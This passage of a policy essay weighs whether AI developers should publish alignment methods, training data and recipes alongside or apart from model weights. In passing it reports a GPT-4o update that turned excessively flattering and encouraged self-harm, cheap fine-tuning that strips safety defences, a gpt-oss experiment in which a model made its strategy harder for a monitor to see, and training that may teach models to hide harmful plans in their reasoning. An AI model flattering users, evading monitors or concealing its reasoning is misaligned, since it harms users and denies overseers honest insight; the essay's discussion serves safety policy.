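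These rules were still a draft on December 3, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Comments were due by November 15, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). But companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since October 16. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases, according to a state media account cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

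That suggests the government doesn't intend to stop open releases for now. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville asks whether automatic licensing will be just extra paperwork or a new way to control what companies release. Two quick registrations can't answer that question, because registration is separate from licensing and the licensing rules aren't yet in force.

Under the draft, a Chinese company that published its training code for everyone could get an automatic licence, while one that wanted to share the same code privately with a foreign university might have to apply for an ordinary licence, unless the work qualified as joint research. This gives a company that is already willing to share its code a small reason to publish it openly, but it gives companies no reason to share code they would otherwise keep private.

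## Should alignment methods be published?

When a model's weights are already public, the case for publishing its alignment methods is stronger than the case against. The main exceptions are materials that are dangerous in themselves, such as prompts about biological weapons, and materials that stop being useful once developers can train on them, such as safety test questions. Neither side has much direct evidence, partly because many published arguments about openness are about weights rather than methods.

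Developers decide separately whether to publish their alignment methods and whether to release their models' weights. Anthropic and OpenAI have published alignment methods for models whose weights they keep private. As Ball and Hackemann (2026) explain in *Position*, Anthropic's "Constitutional AI" has a model criticise and revise answers according to written principles, and OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" teaches a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. DeepSeek releases weights along with part of the method.

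The main argument against releasing weights is that a developer can't take them back. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm. OpenAI returned its users to the previous version, which it couldn't do for gpt-oss because people have their own copies. A published method can't be taken back either, but it isn't a working model, and anyone who wants to misuse an open-weight model already has the weights.

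### Checking and copying safety work

In a *Nature* news article reprinted by Scientific American, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the R1 paper, said that unless developers share much of their process publicly, "it becomes very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks or not". Huan Sun of Ohio State University thinks other companies should put their models through peer review too.

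Anyone can test a finished model for bad behaviour, and for many purposes that is enough. But a test can't show whether a model's chain of thought is harmless because the model makes no harmful plans or because training punished it for writing them down. Tunstall's point is strongest for such questions, where the risk depends on the cause of the behaviour.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues for stricter rules for safety research than for other AI research, because a good average score can hide rare catastrophic failures. Researchers would have to release their code, data, checkpoints and evaluation programs before publication, with documented exceptions for dangerous information. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. However, new papers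 may not cite replications because nobody has had time to do them. The sample was also very small, and one person did all the scoring.

Work on Ai2's models is better evidence that disclosure makes new checks possible. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and tracked how the model memorised and forgot it. The experiment required the full dataset and the saved checkpoints. Mao and colleagues also relied on Ai2's checkpoints when they traced the effect of random rewards to mid-training.

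Publication could also help smaller developers make their models safer. The OpenThoughts team copied another model's reasoning without adding any safety examples, and its student became much more willing to answer harmful requests. A developer that wants to do better can't learn much from the leaders' reports. Casper and colleagues looked at ten of the most downloaded open-weight models of 2025 and found that six developers mentioned choosing training data for safety, two of them in no more than three sentences. Only OpenAI reported testing whether people could retrain its model to be harmful, and nobody mentioned training a model to resist this. (Some may have done these things without reporting them.)

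Some safety methods would take little computing to use. Casper and colleagues cite a published method for filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data that used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. But developers don't always adopt published methods. Ai2 had released Tülu 3's training data, including safety prompts, months before OpenThoughts trained its model without any safety prompts.

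### Are weights enough?

Supporters of open-weight models often say that the weights give researchers what they need. The best data on this comes from *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. For each family, the researchers took up to 100 of the most-cited papers that mentioned it in the title or abstract. Of the roughly 550 papers they reviewed, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights.

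| What researchers did with the weights | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned the model | 67% |
| Examined its internal workings | 27% |
| Compressed it | 27% |
| Modified it in some other way | 16% |
| Continued its pretraining | 8% |
| Combined it with another model | 8% |
| Tested it on different hardware | 1% |

Many papers did several of these things. For comparison, the team reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned closed models and found 137 that used one. In nearly all of them, the researchers only prompted the model and studied its answers. The exceptions were eight papers that fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's service, and the team had to search for those specifically.

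Access to weights makes a lot of research possible, including alignment research that can't be done through a chat interface. For example, one group in Singapore identified layers of Llama 2 and Mistral models that were critical to safety, then edited them to make the models harder to trick into giving harmful answers.

The study can't show that weights are enough, though. None of the eight families has public pretraining data, and Miller and colleagues deliberately left the effect of open data out of their study. Research questions that require the training data can't be answered with these models, so they wouldn't appear in the sample. Of the 174 fine-tuning papers, 149 trained a model on new data, which shows the effect of the added data but reveals little about the effect of the developer's own data. Miller and colleagues name OLMo and BLOOM, which both have public training data, as better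 choices for studying how data affects a model's behaviour and risks.

### Do alignment methods speed up AI?

Alignment researchers have argued for years about whether to share work that also makes AI more capable. A method that gets a model to do what people want also makes the model more useful, which brings in money and may speed up the development of dangerous systems.

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of preference training that uses a reward model. Paul Christiano, who helped develop it at OpenAI, defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that training on good examples worked nearly as well, so RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially, and that safety researchers account for only a small part of AI progress.

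A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought Christiano's view was badly wrong. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, and the critic estimated that it had brought in about $10 billion of extra AI investment, mostly thanks to RLHF. The critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so the extra money was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring very advanced AI forward by a week or two. The critic thought this money would speed up progress three to five times as much as the same amount of other AI investment, which would bring very advanced AI forward by roughly three to ten weeks.

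These are guesses about the effect of a popular product. OpenAI could have kept RLHF secret and still launched ChatGPT, so the downside of publishing the method is only the extra speed it gave everyone else. Neither of them estimated that separately.

Undisclosed recipes also complicated the argument. To isolate the effect of RLHF, commenters compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had fine-tuned the first on answers that reviewers rated highly and trained the second with a reward model. But OpenAI warned in its documentation that its models might have been trained on different data, so nobody outside the company could tell how much of the improvement came from RLHF.

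A second post from 2023, *If interpretability research goes well it may get dangerous*, raised the same worry about research on how models work internally. It urged researchers whose findings could significantly advance capabilities to share them only within a network of organisations that promised not to use them that way. The post conceded that the field probably wasn't close to that point, that secrecy would slow research, and that keeping direct capabilities research private was much more urgent.

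One reply compared interpretability to early cars and software libraries, which improved because thousands of people used them and made small changes. The commenter would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models. This argument seems right for tools, but it is less convincing for a single insight that a company could use the next day.

The AI safety company Conjecture adopted a policy to address this worry. It classed every project as secret, private or public, and any new technical project that could conceivably advance capabilities was to start as secret. Making a private project public required the agreement of everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. The company limited access even among its own staff, reasoning that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep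 it is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

For today's recipes, how strong this objection is depends on which part a developer would publish. An improvement to GRPO helps anyone who wants a stronger model. A list of requests that a model should refuse, or a statement of whether the reward model read the chain of thought, would do very little to raise a rival's mathematics scores. But developers often keep both kinds of material in the same files, so publishing only the second kind takes some work.

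### Attackers, censors and rivals

For open-weight models, it is a weak objection that publishing the details of safety training might help people remove it, because removal is already easy. Casper and colleagues report that outside teams can undo the best defences with a few hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning. Even a defence that lasted thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to undo. The objection is more serious for closed models, whose users can't retrain them freely and would learn something from a list of what the filters detect.

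Future models may also be trained on what people publish. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post, considers moving discussion of new AI threats off the public internet to keep it out of training data. The gpt-oss experiment gives some support to this worry, since fine-tuning the model on documents about a monitor led it to make its strategy harder to see. But the researchers wrote those documents for the experiment and trained the model on them directly, which is very different from including a few papers among trillions of tokens. The post also notes that secrecy would leave researchers outside the main organisations knowing less about the risks they are trying to reduce.

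The case for secrecy is clearer for safety test questions. A safety test would be useless if its questions leaked into training data, as those of MATH-500 did with Qwen2.5. A developer can publish how it built a test and keep some of the questions private.

Ball and Hackemann argue that the methods used to train a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions can also be used to make it refuse questions about history or politics. According to reports they cite, China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Better alignment methods would make this kind of censorship more effective.

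Ball and Hackemann want more disclosure. Governments that censor models already know how, while users can't see which policies and data shaped the answers they get. Publishing a new method may help censors a little, but disclosing how a company used its methods mostly helps that company's users.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety research between rival countries could advance a rival's capabilities or leak sensitive information. It singles out tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Publication carries the same risks and gives no control over who benefits, so those tests are good candidates for secrecy.

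The argument for secrecy is weaker elsewhere. A country has reason to want its rivals' models to behave well, particularly if its own companies use them. American developers, including Microsoft and Nvidia, have also gained from methods that Chinese companies published. Secrecy may not delay rivals for long, since two teams quickly matched DeepSeek's side experiment, though the specialist models in newer recipes would probably lengthen the delay.

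### Would developers stop releasing weights?

The most practical objection is to compulsory publication. A company that had to publish its recipe along with its weights might keep the model closed. Of the eight kinds of research that Miller and colleagues identified in the CSET study, five need the weights and two more mostly do, so losing many open-weight models to get the recipes of a few would be a bad trade for researchers.

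Nobody knows how many companies would react this way. Nvidia and IBM disclose a lot and still release weights, but they have other products to sell. Moonshot depends far more on its models and might well choose differently.

A good answer to this objection is to apply the same rule to closed models, so that a company couldn't escape it by withholding its weights. A rule limited to alignment in the narrow sense would also burden companies much less than one covering the whole recipe.

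### Between full release and secrecy

A developer can also disclose part of a recipe, or show it to only a few people. The table compares what outsiders could do under five arrangements.

| Arrangement | What outsiders could do | What they still couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential access for auditors | Auditors could compare the company's claims with its data, rewards and code | Everyone else would have to trust the auditors |
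| Peer review | Referees could ask for missing details, and readers would see the answers | Repeat the training, unless the data and code came out too |
| Delayed publication | Repeat the training and study its effects, but on an older model | Check a model when it is new |
| Specialist teachers and checkpoints | Compare a model before and after a stage, or repeat the step that merges the specialists | Find out what made each specialist behave as it does |
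| Reward rules without data | See what the developer rewarded, and whether that included the chain of thought | Repeat the run or find strange examples in the data |

**Auditors** can review material that a developer can't or shouldn't publish, such as purchased data and prompts about weapons. Ball and Hackemann regard access for independent auditors as the minimum. Such access is still rare. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM was the only one of thirteen companies that let outside parties such as auditors see its training data. Audits don't help small developers copy good methods, and they can't be relied on when the government overseeing them demands censorship. For that case, Ball and Hackemann want better tests that work without the developer's help.

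DeepSeek added many of the missing settings when R1 was peer reviewed, eight months after the first R1 report. Other teams had already had to find their own settings by then, but they could now compare their recipes with DeepSeek's. Companies would accept a fixed delay more readily than immediate release. However, Moonshot releases a new generation of Kimi about every six months, so a recipe published after a year would be two generations old. It would still be useful for research on what causes a behaviour, but much less useful for deciding whether a new model is safe to use.

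Publishing reward rules may provide the most safety information at the least commercial cost. A developer could state in a few sentences whether it scored the chain of thought. If a reward model produced the scores, outsiders would learn more from access to that model. They could give it two responses with the same harmless answer, one of which openly states a harmful plan in its reasoning. If the reward model scores that response lower, training may have taught the main model to hide such plans. An attacker could reverse the scores to train a harmful model, but there are already cheaper ways to do that.

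Researchers could learn more about causes from specialist teachers and checkpoints, which is why Nathan Lambert, formerly of Ai2, has asked Nvidia for some of its specialists. Releasing them would also lose a developer more of its competitive advantage, since a competitor could use them to train its own student model.

Casper and colleagues discuss a more technical option called proof of training. A developer would use cryptography to prove that it had left out certain data or applied a certain safety method, without showing anyone the data. At present the method requires too much computation for large models, and it works best for proving simple facts, such as whether a document was in the training set. Proving that a reward model had scored responses sensibly would be much harder.

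Developers who withhold parts of their work can still disclose that they are doing so. Navaie's proposal would allow researchers to withhold something if they list it, give the reason, describe the safeguards and how others can get access, and say what would make them reconsider. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), which presents a safety method that uses small add-ons trained to give unsafe answers, covers the first two steps in a release policy of only two sentences. The policy states that the base models and datasets are public and that the researchers are withholding the unsafe add-ons to avoid making harmful capabilities easier to get.
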